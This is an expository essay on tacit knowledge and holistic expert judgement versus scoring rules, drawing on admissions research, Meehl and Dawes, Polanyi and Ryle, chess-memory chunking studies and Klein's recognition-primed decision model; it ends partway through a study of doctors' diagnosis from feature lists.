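# Tacit knowledge and holistic judgement: why experts resist scoring rules, and whether rules can match them

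## The argument that no formula can replace an expert

A university admissions officer typically reads an applicant's school grades, test score, essay and teacher's reference, then recommends admitting or rejecting them. Doctors making a diagnosis and recruiters filling a post also have to combine different kinds of information into one decision. Many of these professionals say that they weigh everything together, that no formula could capture how they do it, and that an institution relying on a score would make worse decisions. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for about seventy years over whether they are right.

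In this research, a *cue* is a piece of information about a case that a person or a rule can use. The grade average and the test score are cues. The essay is also a cue, but a simple formula can use it only after somebody has turned it into a number, say by rating it from 1 to 5. The *criterion* is the outcome the officer is trying to predict, such as first-year grades or whether the student graduates. *Validity* is how well judgements or scores predict the criterion. Researchers usually give it as a correlation between 0, where the scores don't help predict the outcome, and 1, where they predict it perfectly.

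Any comparison between people and formulas holds only for the criterion the researchers picked, and a good criterion is hard to choose. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes remarked that a graduate school would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody has defined well and nobody could measure until at least twenty years after the doctorate. Some admissions officers would add that prediction is only part of their work. "Our job is really to shape the class," one told Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues for *What are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review* (2018), a study of 311 admissions officers at 174 selective American colleges.

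In *holistic judgement*, the officer combines the cues in their head, or a committee combines them through discussion. In *mechanical combination*, the office applies one procedure in the same way to every file. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger et al., 2013) draws this distinction; older studies call the first method "clinical" and the second "statistical" or "actuarial". A *scoring rule* is a simple mechanical procedure that adds up stated cues using fixed weights. One example, from Neumann et al. (2021), weights a test score, a grade and an interview rating equally.

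People still do much of the work under such a rule, since someone has to hold the interview and rate it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress that "statistical" and "clinical" describe ways of combining data, whatever their source. They also concede that the distinction is not always clear. When a reader records an overall "gestalt" impression of a file, one can treat it as another cue for the formula, or as a judgement in which the reader has already combined the information holistically.

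Nearly 95 per cent of the admissions officers whom Bastedo and colleagues surveyed at selective American colleges said they used holistic review, but they meant different things by it. Half meant that they read the whole file. About a fifth meant that they tried to see the applicant as a whole person, and about three in ten that they judged achievements against the opportunities offered by the applicant's family and school. Berkeley received nearly 127,000 first-year applications for autumn 2025, and its readers went through each one at least twice, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Annual Report on Undergraduate Admissions Requirements and Comprehensive Review* (2026). Other countries rely more on formulas. Australia ranks applicants with an algorithm, the ATAR, but nearly 60 per cent of its university students get in by other routes, as Bastedo (2025) notes in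 *Holistic Admissions*.

### The defence in five steps

Professionals seldom set out their case against formulas in full. Put as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Experts know more than they can state.
2. They use that knowledge by letting the weight of each factor depend on the case.
3. A scoring rule contains only stated factors with fixed weights.
4. What the rule leaves out makes the expert more accurate.
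5. So no scoring rule can match the expert.

The knowledge in step 1 is *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. An officer who has read ten thousand essays may sense that a paid coach wrote one of them but be unable to say which sentences gave it away. The officer has no private source of facts about the applicant. An admissions officer at the University of Southern California explains in *Holistic Admission Is Not "Whole"-istic* that readers there have about 20 pages on each person. She still believes wholeheartedly in the method. If she is right, readers' advantage over a formula must come from what experience has taught them to see in those pages.

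Step 2 is that the officer uses this knowledge through what psychologists call *configural judgement*, in which the weight of one cue depends on the values of the others. An officer in Bastedo and colleagues' study said that "the focus or emphasis can shift on each applicant". Another officer, looking at a test score, asks whether the applicant had the time or money for a $3,000 preparation course and could afford to sit the test more than once, so the same score counts for more in one file than in another. Under Berkeley's guidelines, applicants who earn the same recommendation may show quite different patterns of achievement. But where officers spoke only of reading the whole file, Bastedo and colleagues often found it hard to tell how the officers' decisions differed from arbitrary ones.

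Step 3 follows from the definition of a scoring rule, but a rule can take more into account than defenders of judgement tend to allow. Half the surveyed officers took holistic review to mean considering every part of the application, and a rule can do that too if readers score every part. A rule can also include some of the context. In an experiment that accompanied the survey, one group of officers saw where each applicant's grades stood within his own high school, and a rule could add up those percentiles as easily as raw grades. But a scoring rule cannot change its weights because of something in an essay that the rule's author never foresaw.

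The argument then depends on step 4, which is a factual claim about accuracy. Changing the weights from case to case can make predictions better or worse. An officer may discount a low test score because the applicant could sit the test only once, and that may well improve the prediction. The same officer may discount another low score because the essay was charming, or because it was nearly lunchtime. Kuncel and colleagues note that, in selection generally, judges often weight the same cues differently from one candidate to the next, and that this is not a fault if it improves accuracy. To establish step 4, the changes that improve predictions must outweigh those that worsen them across all the files the officer reads, so a few memorable exceptions that turned out well are not enough.

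The dispute draws on two lines of work from the 1950s. The philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge, on which step 1 rests. The psychologist Paul Meehl addressed the argument's conclusion directly in a 1954 book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas.

### Four things that people call a formula

The conclusion in step 5 is about scoring rules. Professionals usually make the broader claim that no *formula* could do their work, and people use "formula" to mean at least four different things.

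The most familiar kind of formula is a rule that experts write themselves. The admissions staff agree that grades matter most and the reference least, and assign points accordingly. Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle here, because the staff can only put into the rule what they can state.

An analyst can get round part of that obstacle by fitting a rule to the experts' past judgements, without asking them for weights. The analyst takes a few hundred files that an officer has already rated and runs a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights for which the weighted sum of the cues comes closest to the officer's ratings. The result is a *model of the judge*, which an office can use in the judge's place. Dawes traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who wanted to find out how people who judged corn made up their minds. Such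 a model can reveal a weight that the officer never stated and may not be aware of, but it cannot pick up a cue that nobody recorded, and it applies the same average weights to every file.

A rule fitted to outcomes does not use the officer's verdicts. The analyst looks for the weights that best predict what later happened to the students, using only the cues in their files when they applied. Experts still have to decide which cues to record and how to code them. The method needs enough past cases and a measured criterion, which excludes aims as distant as self-actualization. A university also has outcomes only for the students it admitted.

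Machine learning has added the *learned model*. A computer program adjusts a large number of internal weights until its outputs fit many examples of experts' decisions or recorded outcomes. Some learned models can take in the text of the essay itself, whereas a scoring rule needs a reader's rating of it. The influence of one cue can depend on all the others. People don't have to specify the factors beforehand and may be unable to identify them afterwards.

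A learned model is a mechanical procedure because it treats every file in the same way, but it need not consist of stated factors with fixed weights, so step 3 is false of it. Someone who accepts all five steps has a reason to distrust points systems and fitted scoring rules, but would need a further reason to conclude that a learned model must also fall short.

### Two meanings of "match"

Step 5 contains another ambiguity. A rule might match an expert by *agreeing* with the expert's verdicts on the same files or by *predicting the outcome* as well as the expert does, and it can do one without the other.

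Dawes describes two applicants to graduate school. One has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the standard admissions test, and a grade average of 3.3. The other has 680 and 3.7. If a department adds the test score to one hundred times the grade average, the first applicant gets 1,080 points and the second 1,050, so the first ranks higher. An admissions officer who reads in the reference that the second applicant held a job all through college may well disagree and prefer the second.

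Now suppose that the officer and the formula disagree on forty such pairs, and that the department admits all eighty people and checks their results some years later. If the officer's pick did better in twenty pairs and the formula's pick did better in the other twenty, the two predicted equally well, even though they disagreed every time. If the formula's pick did better in twenty-five, the formula predicted better than the officer. It could do so only by disagreeing, because a rule that copied the officer perfectly would make the same mistakes and predict only as well as the officer.

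If steps 1 to 3 are true, a scoring rule will sometimes disagree with the expert, and refining its weights will not entirely prevent this. Those steps don't establish whether the rule or the expert is right when they disagree. Only step 4 addresses that, and evidence for it has to come from outcomes.

Admissions offices mostly check whether scores agree, although two readers can agree and both be wrong. At the University of California, Davis, a senior member of staff rereads a file when the reader's score differs from a value predicted from the quantitative data in the application, and then settles the score. Berkeley ordered a further review of 4,246 first-year applications in the 2025 cycle, for reasons such as a gap of more than one point between two readers. The University of California Academic Senate also looks at outcomes, and reports that 93.7 per cent of the latest cohort went on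 to a second year, with a first-year grade average of 3.30. These figures are respectable for the class as a whole, but they do not show whether the readers' scores are valid, because they do not relate each applicant's score to that student's later performance.

Dawes and colleagues report that in the University of Oregon's psychology department, a statistical cut-off could have removed 55 per cent of the applicants whom the admissions committee considered and rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. Dawes tried the cut-off on the following year's applicants before relying on it. He told his colleagues that they would see only the files that had passed, then slipped in failed applicants who seemed to him to have some strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. None of his colleagues noticed, and none rated any of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission.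 Every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength had a counterpart above it with a comparable strength.

Agreement about whom to reject is weak evidence of how well the committee could rank the students it admitted. To test the ranking, Dawes used 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 faculty members rated them on a five-point scale from "outstanding" to having dropped out in academic difficulty, and these ratings served as the criterion. A formula fitted to outcomes, using only the GRE score, the grade average and the selectivity of the student's undergraduate college, reached a validity of .38 when Dawes tested it on students whose records had not been used to set its weights. The committee's ratings, made with more information, reached .19. A formula that only reproduced the committee's ratings would have scored no higher than the committee.

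Both correlations are low, partly because everyone in the sample had already got through selection, which leaves less variation to predict. The committee's figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 23 of the students, as the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. With so few cases, a correlation of .19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.2 to about .55, a range that includes the formula's .38.

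## What experts know but cannot say

The slogan for step 1 of the defence, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. Twenty years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had approached the same subject by asking what a clever person has that a well-informed fool lacks.

### Knowing how and knowing that

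Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it but applies it clumsily.

Telling the opponent when each maxim applies would not be enough, because that would be another maxim, which he could also misapply. Ryle built a regress argument on this. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the person first intelligently considers a rule for doing it. Considering the rule is also an act, so the person would first have to consider a rule for that, and so on, and could never begin. So people must be able to do some things intelligently without first consulting rules. People reasoned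 intelligently before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning, as Ryle pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and a witty person asked for the recipe for a good joke cannot give one.

Ryle's regress argument applies to only one part of a points system for admissions, the rating. Deciding that an essay deserves a 4 rather than a 3 takes judgement, and longer instructions to the raters would not remove the need for it. The regress does not arise when the points are added up, because addition takes no judgement. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep people as raters, but not to let them combine the ratings in their heads.

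Ryle held that a skilled person's success always has reasons that somebody could in principle state, even when nobody manages to.

### From the parts to the whole

Polanyi explained why skilled people can report so little of what they know by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, illustrates them with one of Polanyi's favourite examples, a man hammering a nail. The man attends to the nail, so he has *focal* awareness of it. He also feels the handle pressing on his palm, but he uses that feeling to guide the hammer without attending to it for its own sake. Polanyi called this *subsidiary* awareness. The man attends *from* the feeling in his palm *to* the nail. If he switches his attention to his palm, he is likely to miss.

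According to Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, diagnosis has the same structure. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. The experienced doctor relies on the signs while attending to the disease, and may be unable to say afterwards which signs led to the diagnosis. The doctor could have observed some of them directly, but others may be too slight to notice in isolation.

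In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi supports his view with an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 but accepted it in 1960. The experiment is good evidence that people can use a cue without being able to name it. The experimenters, however, could name the cue, because they had chosen which syllables would be followed by a shock.

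Some of Polanyi's statements go much further. *Rethinking Polanyi's Concept of Tacit Knowledge* (Ray, 2009) quotes a late book in which Polanyi and Harry Prosch write that we must be "forever unable" to specify explicitly how the mind integrates the parts. Tsoukas likewise argues that managers who hope to "convert" their staff's tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge have misunderstood the idea. In 1962, however, Polanyi conceded that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that somebody might find out how cyclists keep their balance. He added that nobody acquires a skill just by learning its fragments.

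A description of a skill might enable a reader to perform it, or it might enable an outsider to predict what the skilled person will do. Polanyi's arguments are mostly against the first possibility. A scoring rule only has to predict the expert's judgements, and if it is fitted to outcomes it doesn't have to do even that.

### Why knowledge stays unsaid

The sociologist Harry Collins has done the most to distinguish the different things people call tacit. In the early 1970s he studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, the TEA-laser, and described it as more like learning a language than gathering information. A referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge. Decades later, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins concluded that he had been treating three different things as one.

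Much of what the laser builders passed on in person was *relational* tacit knowledge, which goes unsaid only because people keep secrets or don't realise what the other person needs to be told. Collins's later study of sapphires, which Gourlay recounts in *'Tacit knowledge'*, a review of empirical research on the subject, shows how hard such knowledge can be to pass on. A Russian group measured the quality of sapphires by a method whose theory physicists already knew. Western scientists could not repeat the measurement and discounted the result until the Russians came to Britain and demonstrated it. Even the Russians did not fully understand their own apparatus. It took much joint work before the two teams began to see how much depended on the thread from which they hung the sapphire, and on details such as how they greased or polished it.

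*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains can do, and balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. The cyclist can't explain it, but Collins thinks science could in principle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. Collins's own example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks it can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on shared standards. He says nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that some genius may do it tomorrow.

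Collins's division helps separate three easily confused claims: that nobody has put the knowledge into words yet, that this expert cannot, and that nobody could. The sapphire case supports only the first. The cyclist cannot explain the skill, but a physiologist might. Only collective knowledge might be impossible for anyone to put into words, and Collins hedges on that. Professionals who say no formula could capture their work usually have evidence that they cannot explain it themselves, and infer that nobody could. Introspection won't settle which claim is true because, as Collins observes, all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person trying to acquire them.

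### A cyclist, a face and a day-old chick

A cyclist leaning at an angle α in a steady turn stays up if the turn is tight enough for the sideways acceleration to offset gravity. This happens when tan α = v²/(gr), where v is the speed, r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For small angles, r ≈ v²/(gα). At 5 metres per second, a lean of 0.1 radians (about six degrees) requires a turn radius of about 25 metres. At twice the speed, the same lean requires a radius of about 100 metres. Polanyi gave the same relation, without the constant, and remarked that nobody learns to ride by learning the formula.

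Riders can also be wrong about what they do. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, reports a study by Doyle, who looked at the marks that wet tyres leave on dry ground. Most riders believe they start a turn by steering the way they want to go. The marks show that, at speed, the front wheel first turns briefly the other way, so Doyle could find out what riders do even though they didn't know it themselves. Gourlay concludes that Polanyi was "completely wrong" about how cyclists balance. That seems too harsh, because Polanyi's formula describes a bicycle that is already leaning, and steering into a fall does catch it. The formula leaves out how a rider starts the lean.

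Faces support Polanyi's argument better. He wrote that any description a witness can give of a person will usually fit millions of others. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial characteristics, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the finished picture was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking.

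These examples show that faces are hard to describe in words, but they can still be described usefully in another form. A phone that unlocks for its owner converts an image of the face into a set of numbers and compares them with a stored set. Those numbers are enough to recognise the face, though no witness could recite them and no listener could make sense of them.

Philosophers often cite chick sexers as experts who cannot say how they do it. Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks on the day they hatch, when they look almost alike. A skilled sexer opens the chick's vent, glances inside for less than half a second and is right about 98 per cent of the time. For a 1987 study, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed and observed a very experienced sexer. They found that much depended on the shape of one small structure, which tends to bulge in males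 and to be flat or hollow in females. They then asked novices to sex the chicks in 18 photographs, told them where to look and what shape to look for, and tested them again. The novices' accuracy rose from slightly better than guessing to about that of a sample of experts on the same pictures.

A few sentences of instruction taught the novices a large part of a visual skill that was supposed to take years of practice. They learned nothing about handling live chicks, let alone a thousand an hour, and the experts were judging photographs, which is not their usual task.

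### When experts give the wrong reasons

Experts asked to explain a judgement will often give reasons, but those reasons may be false. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the real causes of their choices, so they give explanations that sound plausible.

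Choosing between identical stockings is quite different from diagnosing a patient, and the critics Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more reliably if they speak while doing the task. But the finding is a problem for both sides of the dispute over formulas. A scoring rule built from experts' stated reasons may contain the wrong cues or the wrong weights. The finding also casts doubt on step 2 of the defence, to the extent that it relies on experts' own reports that they shift the weights to suit each case. An admissions officer who reports doing this could be as mistaken as the cyclist is about the handlebars.

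### What the neonatal nurses noticed

The best-known attempt to identify the cues that experts use without stating them took place in a neonatal intensive care unit, where premature and very ill babies can develop life-threatening infections. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes this attempt. In that article, Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had long studied skilled experts, tried to find out where they disagreed.

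Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could detect infections in premature babies before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses could not describe how they did it. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter took them through specific incidents instead of asking for general rules, and probed for what they had seen and what it had suggested to them. The interviews produced a range of cues and patterns, including some that researchers had not yet described in print. A few were the reverse of the signs that infected adults show. For example, Klein writes in *Sources of Power* that infected adults tend to become more irritable, whereas an infected premature baby becomes less so. If a baby who has always cried when lifted for weighing does not cry one day, an experienced nurse takes it as a warning.

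In a related study, Crandall and a colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital, then wrote a training programme to teach new nurses the early signs. The experienced nurses' knowledge had been tacit in that they couldn't state it when asked, but with the right questions, they and the interviewers could state enough of it to teach.

The nurses' accuracy is much less clear. Kahneman and Klein give no figures, and interviews about remembered incidents could not supply them, because nurses are more likely to remember the babies they were right to worry about than those they worried about needlessly. To measure accuracy, someone would have to record each nurse's suspicions about every baby before the laboratory results came back, then count both missed infections and false alarms. The agreement of nurses at the second hospital helps to show that the cues were not peculiar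 to one ward, but it doesn't show how often the nurses were right.

Other stories of expert intuition have the same gap. In his review, Gourlay retells one about a nurse who felt that something was wrong with a patient after surgery. The doctor saw nothing alarming in the vital signs, and the patient later died of complications. Gourlay also describes a lime-kiln operator who walked out of an interview because the kiln didn't "sound right" and could not explain further. The account leaves out whether anything was wrong with the kiln.

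### Whether experts leave rules behind

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, drew a more radical conclusion about expertise in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that a novice follows rules an instructor can state, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience the learner relies less on these rules, and the expert simply sees what to do. If so, interviews with experts would recover at best the rules they had used as beginners.

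Understanding Society's *Tacit knowledge* (2009) explains that Hubert Dreyfus's position was phenomenological, meaning it started from what skilled activity is like for the person doing it. Such evidence can show that an expert consults no rule, but not that the expert's behaviour follows no pattern, since a thing can conform to a rule without consulting it, as a planet does. Polanyi thought that skilled people follow rules "not known as such" to them, a phrase from *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that Tsoukas quotes.

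Behaviour can follow a pattern even if there are no hidden rules in the head. Gourlay describes movement researchers who explain the switch from walking to running as an automatic result of how muscles, nerves and skeleton work together. They would agree with the Dreyfuses that the runner applies no rule, but they still model the switch. Experts also don't always leave their rules behind for good. In work by Patel and colleagues that Gourlay reviews, doctors' biomedical knowledge stayed in the background during routine diagnosis and came back when they ran into a problem.

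In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Knowing where to buy a newspaper means knowing, of some place, that one can buy a newspaper there. By the same reasoning, they argued, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They rejected Ryle's regress, arguing that people can act on a fact without first contemplating it. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob knows that turning it will work, but doesn't have to think about it first.

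An obvious objection is that a spectator can watch a cyclist and know that *that* is a way to ride, yet fall off at the first attempt. Stanley and Williamson answered that the rider thinks of the way of riding in a practical manner and the spectator does not. Critics suspect that this practical manner is just the skill under another name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that appealing to inner mental states to settle the dispute begs the question against Ryle.

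The argument about scoring rules depends little on whether Ryle or Stanley and Williamson are right. Even if the cyclist knows a fact, as Stanley and Williamson hold, the cyclist may be able to express it only by riding and saying "like this". And an observer may be able to say why the cyclist's ability works even if, as Ryle holds, it consists of no set of facts.

Step 1 is true as a claim about self-report, since experts often cannot list the cues they use and sometimes list the wrong ones. Its defenders would need further evidence to show that nobody else could identify those cues, and Polanyi himself gave a reason to think someone could. He wrote in *Personal Knowledge* that an apprentice who watches a master unconsciously absorbs even the rules that the master follows without knowing it (quoted in Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*). If an apprentice can learn from examples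 what the master cannot say, a researcher or a model trained on the master's decisions may be able to as well.

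## How experts recognise patterns

Much of what psychologists know about learning from examples in this way comes from studies of chess players. Chess is useful for this research because wins and losses determine players' ratings independently of their reputation, and experimenters can count how many pieces a player remembers.

### What a master sees in five seconds

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. Masters thought of good moves almost at once, while weaker players spent a long time working out the consequences of bad ones. Masters did not look much further ahead or consider more moves than weaker players, and may have considered slightly fewer. De Groot remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

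De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put back 23 or 24 pieces out of 25. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a Class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner. After seeing a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game for five seconds, the master placed about 16 correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

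The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of what de Groot's masters had managed. Chase and Simon attributed this to their choice of positions, some of which came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that some looked "unreasonable". On nine new positions from a book of puzzles taken from master games, he placed 81 per cent of the pieces correctly. He recognised four of these positions but recalled them hardly better than the other five, so he was not simply remembering famous games.

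Chase and Simon proposed that the master stores and recognises familiar patterns of pieces as single units, called *chunks*. Readers of English similarly remember "elephant" as one word instead of eight letters. If short-term memory has room for about five chunks and each contains four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces with an ordinary memory. A random board has few familiar patterns, so the master has to remember it almost piece by piece, as a beginner does.

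### Finding chunks in the pauses

This explanation would be circular if the only evidence for chunks were the recall they are supposed to explain. Chase and Simon therefore also videotaped the players copying a position that stayed in view. They assumed that a player took in one chunk at each glance. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance, so in the memory task Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks.

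They then checked whether the pieces inside these boundaries were related in chess terms. Two pieces are related if one attacks or defends the other, or if they stand on adjacent squares or share a colour or type. Pairs that a player placed in quick succession had several of these relations far more often than expected by chance, while pairs on either side of a long pause were close to chance. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three very common kinds: pawn chains, a castled king with its defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

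Chase and Simon expected all three players to recall the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger. His first chunks were larger, at 3.8 pieces on average against the beginner's 2.4, but, contrary to the prediction, he also recalled more of them, nearly eight per middle-game position against five or six for the others. He may have been grouping chunks into larger units, or working out where some pieces ought to be. Guesswork can place many pieces correctly in chess. De Groot found that setting up the most typical position from master games would get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right.

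The experiment was also very small, with only one master, who was not playing much at the time. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, ran a larger version with 26 players, who placed pieces one at a time on a computer screen. Masters recalled 92 per cent of the pieces in game positions, players in the class just below master 57 per cent, and Class A players 32 per cent. On random boards the figures were 19, 14 and 12 per cent. The two-second boundary held up well. After Gobet and Simon allowed for the time taken to move the mouse, about 80 per cent of the intervals within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1 per cent of those between glances.

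### Where the figure of 50,000 patterns comes from

Nobody has counted the patterns a chess master knows, though writers on expertise often put the number at 50,000, and Kahneman and Klein give a range of 50,000 to 100,000. In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that recalled chess positions by recognising stored chunks. It performed about as well as a Class A player, and they extrapolated that it would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks to perform like a master. Later writers often shortened this range to 50,000, which is roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows.

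The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that 2,500 chunks might be enough. He suggested that a single chunk could stand for the same arrangement of pieces anywhere on the board, in either colour. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Reflecting a board from left to right preserves every attack and defence but puts most patterns on unfamiliar squares. Masters' recall fell from 77 to 63 per cent with these reflections, which suggests that chunks contain more than the relations between pieces. Reflecting the board from top to bottom, which swaps White's patterns with Black's, made no reliable difference.

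Gobet and Simon gave the same task to a program that had learned its chunks from several thousand grandmaster positions. To learn them, it looked at 20 squares in each position and grouped the pieces near each one. It sorted each group through a branching series of tests, adding a new branch whenever it met a new pattern. To recall a position, it again looked at 20 squares, about as many as a person can look at in five seconds, and put back the pieces in any pattern it recognised. Reflecting the positions from left to right lowered the program's recall by 11.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.3 for the human players.

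The close agreement is good evidence that chunks include the squares on which the pieces stand, which removes Holding's main reason for a low estimate. It is weaker evidence for the number 50,000. In the simulation, the percentage of pieces recalled, R, rose with the logarithm of the number of stored patterns, N:

R = a + b log N

where a and b are constants. Going from 5,000 patterns to 10,000 therefore improved recall by as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. With a relation like that, a small error in measuring a master's recall, or in modelling where the master looks, becomes a large error in the number of patterns. I would trust the estimate only to the nearest power of ten.

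### Templates, and the masters' small edge on random boards

Two findings did not fit the original theory. If masters kept a position only in short-term memory, a distracting task between seeing the board and rebuilding it should make them forget most of the position, but in several experiments the task had little effect on their recall. Masters also recalled some groups of pieces much larger than Chase and Simon's chunks. In the 1996 experiment, the largest group in each unaltered position averaged 11 pieces for masters and six for Class A players.

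Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that patterns a player meets very often grow into *templates*. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, plus slots that the player can fill within seconds with details of the current position. For example, when a master glances at a position from the Panov-Botvinnik Attack, a well-known opening, a few chunks bring the template to mind. The template supplies the pieces usually found in that opening, and the master then corrects whatever is different in this game. Templates also link to plans and typical moves, so recognising the position suggests what to do next.

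In 1995 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a more general theory, *long-term working memory*. They argued that practice lets experts store new information from their own field directly in long-term memory and retrieve it quickly. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, use the idea to explain how experts pick out the relevant cues so fast. In both theories, experts get round the limits of short-term memory. Template theory is easier to test because it exists as a program that produces recall scores, whereas Ericsson and Kintsch described their theory mostly in words.

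Later studies also corrected Chase and Simon's finding that masters have no advantage on random boards. Masters have a very small but reliable advantage, which Reingold et al. (2001) attribute to familiar chunks that occasionally occur by chance. Someone who knows 50,000 patterns will recognise more of these than someone who knows 1,000. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* compared human players with a later version of the chunking program and found the same advantage in both, most clearly when they had longer to look. The theory can therefore explain what seemed to be an exception to it.

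Remembering a position is different from playing it well. In 1982 Holding and a colleague found that stronger players chose better moves in random positions even though they remembered those positions no better than weaker players. Gobet and Simon reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while looking ahead, and that familiar patterns may appear after a few moves. This is plausible, but a memory test on the starting position cannot confirm it.

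### A fire commander's single option

In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues extended research on recognition beyond the laboratory by studying the officers who command firefighters at the scene. According to Kahneman and Klein, the commanders usually thought of only one option. The researchers had expected them to compare just two when under time pressure.

Klein called his account of how this works the *recognition-primed decision* model. Suppose a commander arrives at a house with a fire on the upper floor. She first recognises the kind of fire it is, so she knows what to look for and how it is likely to spread. This brings to mind one plausible action, which is to send a crew up the inside stairs with a hose. She then imagines carrying it out. If it works in her imagination, she gives the order. If she pictures the stairs catching fire behind the crew, she changes the plan, perhaps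 by having a second crew keep water on the stairs. If she can't easily fix the plan, she drops it and imagines the next most plausible action, so she considers options one at a time and never scores them against each other.

The commander can stop looking once she finds a plan that will work. An admissions officer has to choose among thousands of applicants, most of whom could probably do the course. The officer may well recognise what kind of applicant a file describes, but the model doesn't explain how to rank that applicant against the others.

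The evidence for the model comes largely from interviews about particular incidents, like those Crandall later held with the neonatal nurses. The method works well for finding cues, but a commander may forget an alternative she briefly considered, particularly if her plan went well.

As with the nurses, accuracy is harder to establish. Researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, who might say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Such opinions probably separate good commanders from mediocre ones. But each fire happens only once, so nobody can see what another plan, another commander or a written rule would have achieved. Finding that respected commanders consider only one option does not show that it is the best one.

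Recognition can also be fast and wrong. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down. The disaster led the US Navy to fund research on decisions under stress, and Klein's colleagues have studied the incident in detail.

### When a list of symptoms makes doctors worse

If experts recognise patterns, asking them to consider the parts one by one might hinder them. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004), in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis*, tested this with doctors. They noted that clinicians usually report fewer features of a case than they later agree are present. They listed every feature visible in photographs of skin conditions. The lists were accurate, but only some of the features mattered for the diagnosis.

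In the experiment, as Larrick and Feiler describe it, residents, family doctors and dermatologists saw the photograph alone, the list alone, or the list followed by the photograph. The residents, who were still training, diagnosed more accurately when they read the list before looking at the photograph, presumably because the list drew their attention to things they would have missed. The family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list, even when they then saw the photograph.

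The result for the experienced doctors is surprising because the list contained no false information, and those who saw the photograph after reading the list had all the information that the photograph-only group had. One explanation is that itemising features impairs expert perception. A dermatologist who has just read a list of a dozen features may see them separately in the picture and miss the pattern that would have been obvious at first glance.

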